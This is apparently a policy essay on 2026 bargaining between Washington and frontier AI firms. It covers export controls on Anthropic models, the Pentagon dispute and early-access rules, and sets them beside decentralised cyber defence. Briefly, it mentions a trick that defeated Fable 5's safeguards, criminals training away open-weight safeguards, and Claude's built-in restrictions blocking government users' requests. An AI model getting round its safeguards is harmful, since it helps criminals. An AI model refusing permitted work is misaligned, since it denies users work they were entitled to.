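Even if the government was right about Fable 5, restricting access by nationality was a poor way to limit the risk. A trick that defeats the safeguards works equally well for criminals in Ohio and Minsk. Mythos 5 was already restricted to vetted organisations, so taking it away from ENISA would not stop the public from misusing Fable 5. It would have made more sense to suspend Fable 5 for everyone until Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards, and to let vetted defenders keep using Mythos 5.

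The best defence of the order is that Commerce had no better tool that could take effect in one evening. Just Security notes that Commerce had often used this type of letter to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter takes effect without waiting for a new rule. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of proportionate remedies and of a standard way to judge such risks. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process with a basis in law.

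Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. That seems right about the motive, since the shutdown hit American customers too. But an agency that loses access because of a dispute over someone else's product is no better protected than one Washington meant to punish.

### Distrust and departures

Many commentators predicted that the order would drive customers to competitors. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, and that Chinese open-weight models appeal to them because no country can suddenly ban their use. In *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab argues more cautiously that unilateral control might give the United States more leverage in the short term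 but encourage allies to depend on it less later.

Some of the supposed evidence is older than the order. The European Commission published its plan for technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the letter. The order probably strengthened support for the plan and for similar projects elsewhere, but it did not start them.

Governments that distrust American technology also find it hard to stop using it. Kerry was acting secretary of commerce in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how American intelligence collected data from internet companies. European governments were furious, Chancellor Angela Merkel called for a European internet, and the EU's highest court later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Yet Nolan cites EU figures showing that the bloc still gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside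 the EU. A fall in foreign sales of American models would be the clearest sign of damage, but those predicting a mass departure don't provide sales figures that show one.

But switching from Fable 5 to another model is much easier than moving a ministry's records out of an American cloud, so the Snowden precedent may understate the risk to AI firms. CEPA's argument is most convincing for ordinary uses, where a Chinese model is good enough. Clients who needed the best model for cyber defence had fewer alternatives in June, most of them also American.

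### Access since July

ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners received it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). About 156 days had passed since Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April, and the export controls had been in force for only 18 of them. The controls may have slowed the talks for longer, but ENISA also waited more than two months after Commerce lifted them. Most of Europe's delay therefore came from ordinary negotiations with a company that limits access to its best model.

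ENISA still had some frontier AI in the meantime. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in early July that the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber from OpenAI while it negotiated with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. By September ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra alongside Mythos 5, which it had waited five months to get. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, but ENISA did not get it.

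Regnier attributed the September access to constructive work with Anthropic. But an agreement with a company cannot bind the American government, and when Commerce lifted the controls, it kept the power to withdraw access again. American officials also help review applications for Anthropic's top tier, so they can influence who gets access in the first place.

A formal guarantee would have to limit that power, for example by requiring notice, published reasons or continued service for allied defenders during a dispute. In July the Commission published an action plan that seeks more structured access to advanced models. The EU and the United States had also committed in their trade framework to pursue mutual recognition of cybersecurity rules. Neither step gives ENISA a right to advance notice. At the end of September President Trump reached a pact with AI companies, but it lets them police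 themselves, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026), and self-policing does not guarantee foreign defenders access to the models.

### A cut-off without a demand

In June, Washington showed that it can withdraw a frontier model from its allies within hours. To use that power as leverage, it would also have had to tell them what they could do to get the model back. The known demand was for Anthropic to deal with Fable 5's safeguards. Washington does not appear to have asked its allies for anything, so Brussels could not have ended the shutdown by making a concession.

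Washington might have won a concession more quietly in one of two areas. One is European regulation, which the Trump administration had long criticised. EU and American officials were discussing a new technology dialogue that would cover frontier models, but Regnier said on 1 July that the EU's laws were not up for negotiation.

The other is Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of chips and critical minerals. The EU and several European governments joined it in late June, while the controls were still in force. There is little public evidence that they joined in exchange for access to the models, although the timing is suggestive and a private bargain may yet come to light. Washington had been recruiting members for months, Europe has its own reasons to want secure supplies, and ENISA still had to wait until September for Anthropic to give it access to Mythos 5.

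Even if Washington had asked for a concession, it might have got little, because the size of a concession depends on the gap between the two sides' losses. Europe could still use OpenAI's model and older ones from Anthropic, which limited its loss. The shutdown also hit American companies and damaged a leading AI firm, so America's own loss was unusually large. A targeted cut-off that spared American customers would have been a much more believable threat. Anthropic now checks the legal identity of organisations in its verification programme, which should make such a cut-off easier next time.

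Europe also has leverage, because the United States depends on allies for parts of the chip supply chain, including the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. This mutual dependence gives Washington a reason not to push too hard, though few people expect the Netherlands to stop selling the machines over a dispute about ENISA.

### What the Emirates gave for chips

The United Arab Emirates offers a better example of a concession. It wanted to become a centre for AI and needed large numbers of American chips. In 2023 the United States began requiring licences to export the most advanced ones to the Gulf. American officials were worried about the Chinese ties of G42, the leading Emirati AI company.

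G42 began removing Chinese equipment, and its investment arm sold its holdings in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement that gave the American and Emirati governments security assurances. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two countries announced a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus. The Emirates promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to keep chips from unauthorised users. It also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. Draft terms reportedly allowed the Emirates up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with about a fifth going to G42 and most of the rest to American companies operating in the country.

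In this case the United States withheld chips that the Emirates badly wanted, said what it would take to get them, and received much of what it had asked for. The Emirates had money to offer and no other supplier of equally good chips. The deal also cost the Emirates less than the announced terms suggest, because its investments in American data centres may earn a return. Cutting ties with Chinese companies was probably the greater sacrifice.

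Chips are harder to take back than model access, which matters for later bargaining. Once the chips are in Abu Dhabi, the United States cannot switch them off with a letter, although it can refuse to license the next shipment, and American companies will run many of the chips. Users of a model that Anthropic hosts can lose access the same evening a letter arrives, so they remain vulnerable to a cutoff whatever they have already conceded.

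In June 2026, Washington's order cut off every foreign person's access to the strongest models, with no exception for the United Arab Emirates, which had spent years becoming a trusted partner. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, later told Axios that trusted partners should help set such controls rather than simply have them imposed.

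## Does the leverage belong to the firm or to its government?

Anthropic objected to the June order but still switched off both models the same evening. If a foreign hospital cannot do without a model like Fable 5, the leverage over that hospital may therefore belong to Washington rather than the firm, because Washington can order the firm to switch the model off whenever it likes. But a firm that its own government also needs might be able to bargain. Anthropic had refused a direct demand from the Pentagon less than four months before the June order.

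### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control.

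These limits were only contractual. Once Anthropic had delivered a model to the military's systems, it could not see what users asked, change the model or shut it down, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon was therefore much safer from a sudden cut-off than a hospital that uses Claude on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's main leverage over the Pentagon was that it could refuse to supply the next model.

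In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run such weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI in either way, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). The dispute was mostly about who should decide. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes an official who thought negotiating individual uses with a supplier was unworkable.

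On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Hegseth said he would otherwise declare the firm a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War emergency law, to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that Claude was essential, even though the first implied that it was too risky to use.

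Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all business with the firm, including work unrelated to defence.

Losing the contract was a minor threat. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about a third of 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which had reached $30 billion by April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*. The ban on contractors was far more dangerous. Anthropic told a court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon had a lot of leverage over Anthropic,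 but mostly through its hold over Anthropic's other customers rather than its own purchases.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures later that month, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The Pentagon was free to pick another supplier, but not to organise a boycott. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because the day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

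The other case, under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, went to a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the label, and on 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term rather than Anthropic's political views. The judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One such incident, which the government stressed before Judge Lin, is weak evidence about the version the military used, because it involved a civilian health agency running the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

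On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

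The Pentagon has good reasons to buy from another supplier, but they don't explain why a contractor that makes boots should stop using Claude for its payroll. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over its lawful uses. Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine?*, adds that if every supplier sets its own rules, an operation could comply with one firm's policy but break another's during a crisis.

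### What Mythos changed

Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos Preview before announcing it on 7 April. Ten days later, Amodei met the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, at the White House. Parts of the intelligence community and CISA, the federal cyber agency, were already testing the model, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic's peace talks* (2026). A source close to the talks said it would be "grossly irresponsible" for the government to go without it. One official says in Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic.

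Mythos made Anthropic more welcome in Washington, but it probably did not save the firm from the government-wide ban, because Judge Lin had already blocked it in March. Anthropic had also hired consultants close to Trump, and some officials thought the fight was doing more harm than good.

The model did not change the Pentagon's position either. Both sides kept the Pentagon dispute out of the White House talks, and the day after Anthropic announced Mythos, the appeals court refused to suspend the label. RUSI reports that after the G7 summit in June, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. The government still went on defending the label in court.

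The new models' abilities also made Anthropic a target for export controls. Fried writes that the Commerce Department reportedly lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and give the government access to future models before their public release. If so, the government got more from Anthropic in 18 days than the Pentagon had in months of pressure. The controls hurt more because they shut down Anthropic's best products for every customer. But the demand for better safeguards was also easier to accept, because Anthropic already promotes AI safety, whereas it considered its two military limits part of the reason it existed.

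By December, Anthropic had lost its Pentagon contracts and had reportedly agreed to show the government new models early, but it had kept both limits. The Pentagon had given up Claude and spent more than six months replacing it.

### The next supplier in line

Replacing Claude was slow at first. In March, American forces were using Anthropic products in operations in Iran, and the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to begin the transition away from them, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Scientific American explains that staff had to remove Claude from each system separately, and that any replacement needed security approval before it could go on a classified network.

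But about 90% of the transition was complete by 10 September, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model, from any company, had been a mistake. He also said that users of Maven, a military data system, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, far faster. Michael had led the fight with Anthropic, so he had reason to praise the replacements. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, but attributed the difference to features missing from the government's platform.

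Claude was hard to replace, which gave Anthropic some time but no concession. The Pentagon needed the firm most during the transition away from Claude, and Trump responded by threatening "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. Amodei had already offered to help.

Anthropic's bargaining position depended heavily on its competitors. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's red lines. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, which gave the Pentagon another frontier supplier regardless of how good the deal's safeguards were. Amodei dismissed those safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to staff, though he was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI was replacing his company.

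Suppose that three rivals could each replace Anthropic, and that each independently has an 80% chance of refusing the government's terms. The chance that all three refuse is only

0.8³ ≈ 51%

The government would have roughly an even chance of finding a willing supplier, even though each firm would probably say no. A firm that expects the government to find another supplier has less reason to refuse. Developers could strengthen their position by agreeing on common limits, much as fifty hospitals can by buying together. However, competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. RUSI similarly argues that when governments seek access to new models, firms that negotiate separately are easier to pressure than firms with a shared standard.

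### Early access and the release of GPT-5.6

The government has also gained influence over when firms release new models. On 2 June 2026 Trump issued an executive order that called for a voluntary framework in which developers would let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, ahead of any other partner. The threshold for coverage is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it consistently. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

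Soon after the export-control letter of 12 June, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Fried reports that OpenAI agreed and that at first only a small group of approved partners could use the model while federal agencies tested it.

No law requires a developer to get a licence before selling a frontier model, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the current arrangement a licensing system in practice. The order gives officials a way to see a model before its release, and they can then ask the developer to delay it. The developer knows from Anthropic's experience that Commerce can shut a model down in one evening, so it's hard to call the developer's consent entirely voluntary.

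Developers may have other reasons to cooperate. RUSI points out that early access can help a firm win government contracts, and OpenAI has restricted its riskiest cyber features on its own initiative. The request delayed wider access to GPT-5.6 but did not stop it.

A proper licensing system would at least have published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework. This secrecy probably gives the government more leverage over firms, because a firm that doesn't know the rules has to stay on good terms with the officials who apply them.

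### What each side can use

The table lists the main instruments on each side.

| Instrument | What happened in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Firm: refusal | Anthropic kept its two limits | a rival can take the work |
| Firm: relocation | remained a theoretical option for Anthropic | staff, investors and data centres are mostly in the United States |
| Firm: expertise | Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos | government testers can check what the firm tells them |
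| Firm: lobbying | Anthropic hired consultants close to Trump | it won a meeting, but the label stayed |
| Firm: public standing | former judges, retired officers and rivals' employees backed Anthropic in court | the appeals court still ruled against it |
| State: procurement | the Pentagon cancelled contracts and barred contractors from using Claude | courts can limit it, and direct sales were a tiny share of revenue |
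| State: export control | Commerce's order led Anthropic to switch off two models | it also hurts American customers |
| State: emergency powers | Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act | a court might not let the government rewrite a firm's terms |
| State: prosecution | Trump threatened criminal consequences | prosecutors need a crime and a conviction |

Relocation is probably the firm's weakest option. A company could open an office in London fairly quickly, but moving its data centres would take years. Commerce could also try to stop it from taking its model weights abroad, and the legal case for controlling weights is stronger than the case for controlling a hosted service.

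The state could also become a part-owner of the firm. RUSI notes that Trump has favoured government stakes in AI companies since the United States took 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. An owner can influence a firm without the publicity of a ban or a lawsuit.

The government would find it much easier to take an existing model than to keep a seized company at the frontier. The Pentagon already had working copies of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off, but they would soon have become outdated. Building a successor takes researchers, who can resign and join a competitor. This protects firms somewhat from seizure, but does little to protect them from a government that only wants them to change a contract or delay a release.

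### Who advises the government

The strongest argument for corporate power is that officials rely on frontier firms both for the models and for information about what the models can do. In June, officials had to judge the danger of Fable 5 largely from the conflicting accounts of Amazon and Anthropic, which both had a stake in the answer. RUSI reports that the White House and Anthropic then began working on a framework for assessing how serious a model's flaws are. A firm that helps write such a framework can shape future decisions without making threats.

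This influence is real, but the government has other sources of advice. CAISI tests frontier models, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers ran their own evaluations of each version of Claude before using it. Independent tests like these make it harder for a firm to exaggerate a danger or hide one.

Firms also depend on the state for things that no rival can supply, including courts to enforce their contracts, police to pursue anyone who steals their models, permission to sell abroad, and approval for the power lines and generating plants that feed their data centres. The White House does not control all of this, since local authorities and utilities make many of the decisions about electricity. Courts can also side with a firm against the executive, and Anthropic's biggest victory over the government in 2026 came from a federal judge.

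In an open disagreement about access, Washington has more leverage than any one firm. The firms probably have more influence over technical questions that get less attention, such as which test results count as dangerous. They also have far more leverage over most other governments. Fried quotes Pope Leo XIV's warning, in his encyclical on AI, that private companies now have more resources than many states. A small dependent state has no export controls or large defence budget to use against Anthropic, so the firm can usually set the terms unless Washington intervenes.

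### Beijing and its developers

Chinese developers have less room to resist their government. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank quoted by Fried, says that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries" between state, military and private sector. This is a view from a rival country, and it makes the system sound more uniform than it is, since Chinese AI companies compete fiercely with one another. But the government's formal powers are extensive. Since August 2023, it has required developers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the services to the public in China. This is much closer to open licensing than the American framework is.

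Since September 2021, China has also required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. The government may therefore know about a flaw before a patch exists, and could use it for attack as well as defence. Later that year Alibaba, which develops the Qwen AI models, reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source software, to the software's maintainers without promptly telling the ministry. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months.

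Chinese business leaders who challenge their government in public can face much harsher consequences. In November 2020 regulators halted the record share sale of Ant Group, a financial company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. It is hard to imagine a Chinese AI developer publicly refusing a military demand, suing the defence ministry and winning in one of two courts.

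Beijing's control over its developers gives it less leverage abroad because many of their best models are open-weight. It cannot recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that foreign hospitals have downloaded, although it could stop Z.ai from releasing a successor.

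## Can defence work without a dominant supplier?

Neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch off a model that a hospital has already downloaded. But the hospital still has to find flaws in its systems, install patches and monitor its network. In decentralised defence, many independent parties share this work, and none of them can switch off the protection for everyone. Economic theory gives a serious reason to doubt that such arrangements last.

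### Peasants, bandits and lords

Konrad and Skaperdas (2006), in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, imagine a country without a government, where everyone chooses to be a peasant or a bandit. Each peasant has one unit of effort. A peasant who spends x of it on self-defence has 1 − x left for farming and saves a share p(x) of the crop from bandits. The peasant therefore keeps

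p(x) × (1 − x)

In the simplest case p(x) = x, so a peasant who spends 30% of their effort on defence saves 30% of the crop. Peasants do best by spending half their effort on defence, which leaves them with a quarter of what they could produce in a peaceful country (½ × ½). People turn to banditry until bandits get no more than peasants do, which happens when half the population are bandits. The other half farm with half their effort, so the country produces a quarter of its potential.

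Sharing a watchtower or a militia protects villagers more efficiently than each peasant standing guard alone. But in a village of k peasants, each gets only 1/k of the benefit of their own contribution. In one of Konrad and Skaperdas's examples, an average contribution of z protects every villager as well as √z spent on self-defence. The table shows what this implies for villages of different sizes.

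| Village | Effort each peasant gives to shared defence | What each keeps, as a share of potential output |
|---|---|---|
| One peasant alone | none | 25% |
| 2 peasants | 6.25% | 35% |
| 10 peasants | 0.25% | 27% |
| 100 peasants | 0.0025% | 25% |
| Any size, if everyone gave the ideal amount | 25% | 39% |

Self-governing villages therefore stay small, which is dangerous when they have predatory neighbours. In the model, these neighbours are lords who hire guards to keep bandits out and warriors to take land from each other. The lords collect everything their protection saves as tribute and spend most of it on fighting, so the country produces little more than it did under anarchy. To stay independent, a village has to match the lords' armies. In the example, this takes half of every villager's effort with two rival lords and 80% with five, and the villagers would be better off submitting.

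Konrad and Skaperdas found no case in which self-governing villages survived among lords. They do not claim to have proved it impossible, and they say their model leaves out the institutions of modern democracy.

### Where software differs

A software patch protects every user equally well, however many there are, whereas a militia protects a large village less well than a small one because each guard can stand in only one place. If protection in the example depended on the village's total effort instead of the average, each villager would get the full benefit of their own contribution, however many neighbours also benefited. The villagers would contribute a quarter of one person's effort in total, whatever the size of the village. If they split this equally, each would keep 47% of potential output in a village of two, 54% in a village of ten and 56% in a village of a hundred.

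Larger groups now do better, and free-riding no longer makes protection disappear as the group grows. Members still contribute too little because they ignore the benefit to others, and one member may end up as the only contributor, as in Varian's models.

The lords' power also rests on the assumption that peasants cannot leave the land. Lords therefore fight over peasants instead of offering them lower tribute, so more competition makes everyone poorer. A hospital can move from Anthropic to OpenAI or to an open-weight model, so competition between AI firms mostly lowers the hospital's costs. The assumption is more accurate for a ministry whose records are in a foreign cloud. It also fits governments, which hold territory. In June, the US government reached foreign hospitals through a company that could not easily leave the United States.

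Two parts of the theory apply well here. First, Konrad and Skaperdas point out that the soldiers and weapons that protect people can also rob them. Similarly, a model that finds a hospital's security flaws can also exploit them. Second, some defensive work cannot be copied. For example, an analyst watching the hospital's network cannot remove an intruder from the water utility's at the same time. When protection depends on such labour, a large group that relies on voluntary contributions will probably have too little of it.

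### Open tools from a government contest

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested whether shared tools could find and fix flaws automatically. In the final, in August 2025, systems built by seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together they found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%.

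The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11 of them, all in Java programs. They wrote none for the six flaws in C programs, an older language common in operating systems, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

Most teams combined two ways of finding flaws. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. A language model can instead read the code, predict where a flaw might be and write an input to trigger it. The two methods help each other. For example, a model can write an input that gets the fuzzer past a check where it was stuck. To repair a flaw, a model writes a patch. The system then rebuilds the program, tries the crashing input again and usually runs the project's tests. If the patch fails, the model tries again.

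Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the teams' code and logs and found that reliability explained most of the gap in scores. Two of the strongest systems stopped making progress partway through, probably because one program needed about a terabyte of disk space. One of the two systems belonged to the New York firm Trail of Bits, which had avoided the most advanced reasoning models because it thought mid-range ones were enough for well-divided problems. Trail of Bits still came second, which supports AISLE's claim that the system around a model matters a great deal. However, it finished ahead of the third team only because that team lost points for inaccurate submissions.

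DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. This understates the cost per flaw, because a "task" could be demonstrating a flaw, patching it, judging someone else's report or linking these together, and several teams could succeed at the same one. The teams spent about $359,000 on compute and models and found 72 different flaws between them, or roughly $5,000 per flaw. A group of hospitals that use the same program could still afford that. Trail of Bits' research director told Cybersecurity Dive that a company using Claude might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on tokens without realising it and learn little, though his estimate may be high because he was talking about a competitor.

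The teams have kept using their tools outside the contest, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 real projects, including Android and Linux, while competing for bonus prizes. FuzzingBrain, the team that came fourth, reports 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers confirmed 43 of these and patched 36, or 58%, compared with about 8% of the flaws that Anthropic had passed on to maintainers by September. FuzzingBrain had an advantage because it reported far fewer flaws and chose its own projects. But the comparison suggests that maintainers can get more use from a small supplier that sends a manageable number of reports than from a large one that sends thousands.

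Anyone can download these tools. In April 2026, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body within the Linux Foundation, took on a framework for running and combining them (Diecks 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). Users still have to check the results, because 20 to 40% of AI-written patches pass automatic tests but are wrong, according to daily.dev's summary of the announcement.

Free software does not make its users independent of the frontier firms either. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated the model credits for the final, and FuzzingBrain's *LLM-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patching* describes a system that uses models from all three. If one firm cut off a user, the tool would need another model. Five of the seven finalists included software that can send requests to different providers, so switching models should be fairly easy. A weaker open-weight model would probably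 find fewer flaws.

Operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the tools. Theori, the third-placed company, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators when Cybersecurity Dive spoke to it. Some operators thought their own staff were enough, and others wanted help but could not get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success working with the American health department on medical devices. This may help hospitals more than free software would, because someone else searches for the flaws and the device maker supplies the fix.

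### Let's Encrypt

Security can also become cheap and automatic through a central supplier that has little power over its users. A website needs a certificate before browsers will trust its encrypted connection. Until the mid-2010s, most website owners bought certificates and installed them by hand, and many did without. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service founded by people from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan, opened to the public in December 2015. It works in four steps:

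1. A program on the website's server asks for a certificate.
2. Let's Encrypt replies with a random value, which the program publishes at a particular address on the site.
3. Let's Encrypt fetches the value, which shows that whoever asked controls the site.
4. It signs the certificate, which usually lasts 90 days, and the program repeats the process before it expires.

At the end of 2015, about 40% of the pages that Firefox users loaded were encrypted. The share later rose above 80%. Free certificates from Let's Encrypt explain only part of the rise, because browsers also began to warn visitors about unencrypted sites. But those warnings would have been much harder on small websites if certificates had still cost money.

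Let's Encrypt is the world's largest certificate authority and serves hundreds of millions of websites, so its mistakes can affect many of them. In early 2020 it found an error in its checks and announced that it would revoke about three million certificates within days. More than a million were still in use at the deadline, and it left them in place to avoid breaking the sites.

Let's Encrypt would still struggle to extract a political concession. Other authorities, including Google, issue free certificates through the same open standard, so a hospital's technician can switch by changing a few settings. In Emerson's terms, Let's Encrypt's clients need the service badly but have nearly perfect alternatives.

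Those alternatives depend on browsers accepting more than one authority. When several Western authorities stopped serving sanctioned Russian organisations in 2022, Russia created its own, but the main international browsers did not recognise it. Websites will also have less time to find another supplier after a cut-off, because industry rules will reduce the maximum life of a web certificate to 47 days by 2029.

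A charity could not easily do the same for frontier AI. Let's Encrypt runs on millions of dollars a year because signing a certificate takes almost no compute, but training a single frontier model can cost hundreds of millions. The open standard is easier to copy. If every defensive tool could use any model through the same interface, as some of the contest systems nearly can, the largest supplier would have less power even if it kept most of the market.

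### Removing flaws before attackers find them

The safest kind of protection needs no supplier once it is built. Microsoft and Google have each found that about 70% of the serious flaws in some of their biggest products were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes in the wrong part of the computer's memory. The 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw was one of these. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most such errors, partly by checking the code when the program is built and partly by stopping the program from going past the end of a piece of memory while it runs.

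Google began writing much of the new code for Android in memory-safe languages. Between 2019 and 2024, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24%, even though most of the old code remained. Old code tends to become safer as people find and fix its flaws, so most of the decline came from changing how programmers write new code. This protection is part of Android's code, so users don't lose it if someone cancels a subscription.

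In a formal proof, engineers write down exactly what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code always does it, and a computer checks every step. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. In a later DARPA project, attackers who already controlled one part of a drone helicopter's computer could not break into the rest, because seL4 kept the parts separate.

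Few programs justify that much labour, and a proof covers only what the engineers thought to specify. Neither a proof nor Rust would stop an attacker who logs in with a stolen password. AI could greatly reduce the labour of rewriting and proof, though. A hospital's supplier might then need a frontier model for only a few months to convert its code, which would give the model's owner much less leverage than selling the hospital a weekly scan.

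Secure-by-design policies are meant to shift more of this work to software companies. In guidance published in 2023, the American cyber agency CISA and its foreign partners asked companies to ship products without shared default passwords and with protections such as two-factor login already turned on. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require makers of connected products to design them securely and supply security updates, with the main duties due to apply from December 2027. Trailing-edge organisations benefit more from secure products than from advice, because they get the protection without hiring anyone. But hospitals often keep scanners and pumps for ten years or more, so the old ones will need other defences for a long time.

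### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned this kind of preference into a general programme in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it d/acc, where "acc" stands for accelerating technology and "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy. Buterin argues that some inventions help attackers and others help defenders, so a society should speed up the defensive ones rather than speed up or slow down everything. People have less need of a powerful protector where defence is easy, as in his example of mountainous Switzerland.

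In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, better locks could reduce banditry and raise output without peasants having to form a village or submit to a lord. A peasant who spends a fraction x of his effort on defence keeps a share p(x) of his crop. If a better lock changes p(x) from x to √x, peasants spend a third of their effort on defence instead of half, bandits fall from 50% of the population to about 42%, and output rises from 25% of its potential to 38%.

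Buterin also worries that a single organisation protecting everyone from dangerous AI would itself be dangerous, so he prefers protection that works without someone deciding who deserves it. Formal proof and safer programming languages fit this description well, but a trusted-access programme does not, because a firm has to choose who joins.

In a 2025 follow-up, *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin accepted that these measures might not be enough. As a fallback, he suggested building AI chips that need regular approval from several international bodies, so that the world could cut its computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. The same approval would apply to every chip, so the bodies could pause all of them or none. This would limit the bodies' leverage because they couldn't single out one country, though they could still threaten to stop everyone.

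The main difficulty with d/acc is that many tools are not clearly defensive or offensive. Buterin's test is easy to apply to Rust but much harder to apply to a model that finds software flaws. Shared defences also need funding. Buterin's call for better ways to fund public goods is sensible, but it leaves open who would pay when the free-riders include large companies.

### The dispute over open-weight models

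Decentralised defence has the most to gain from open-weight models, but they also carry the most risk. An open-weight model helped Hugging Face investigate the attack on it in July 2026. Criminals can use the same model and train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they do with it or take it back.

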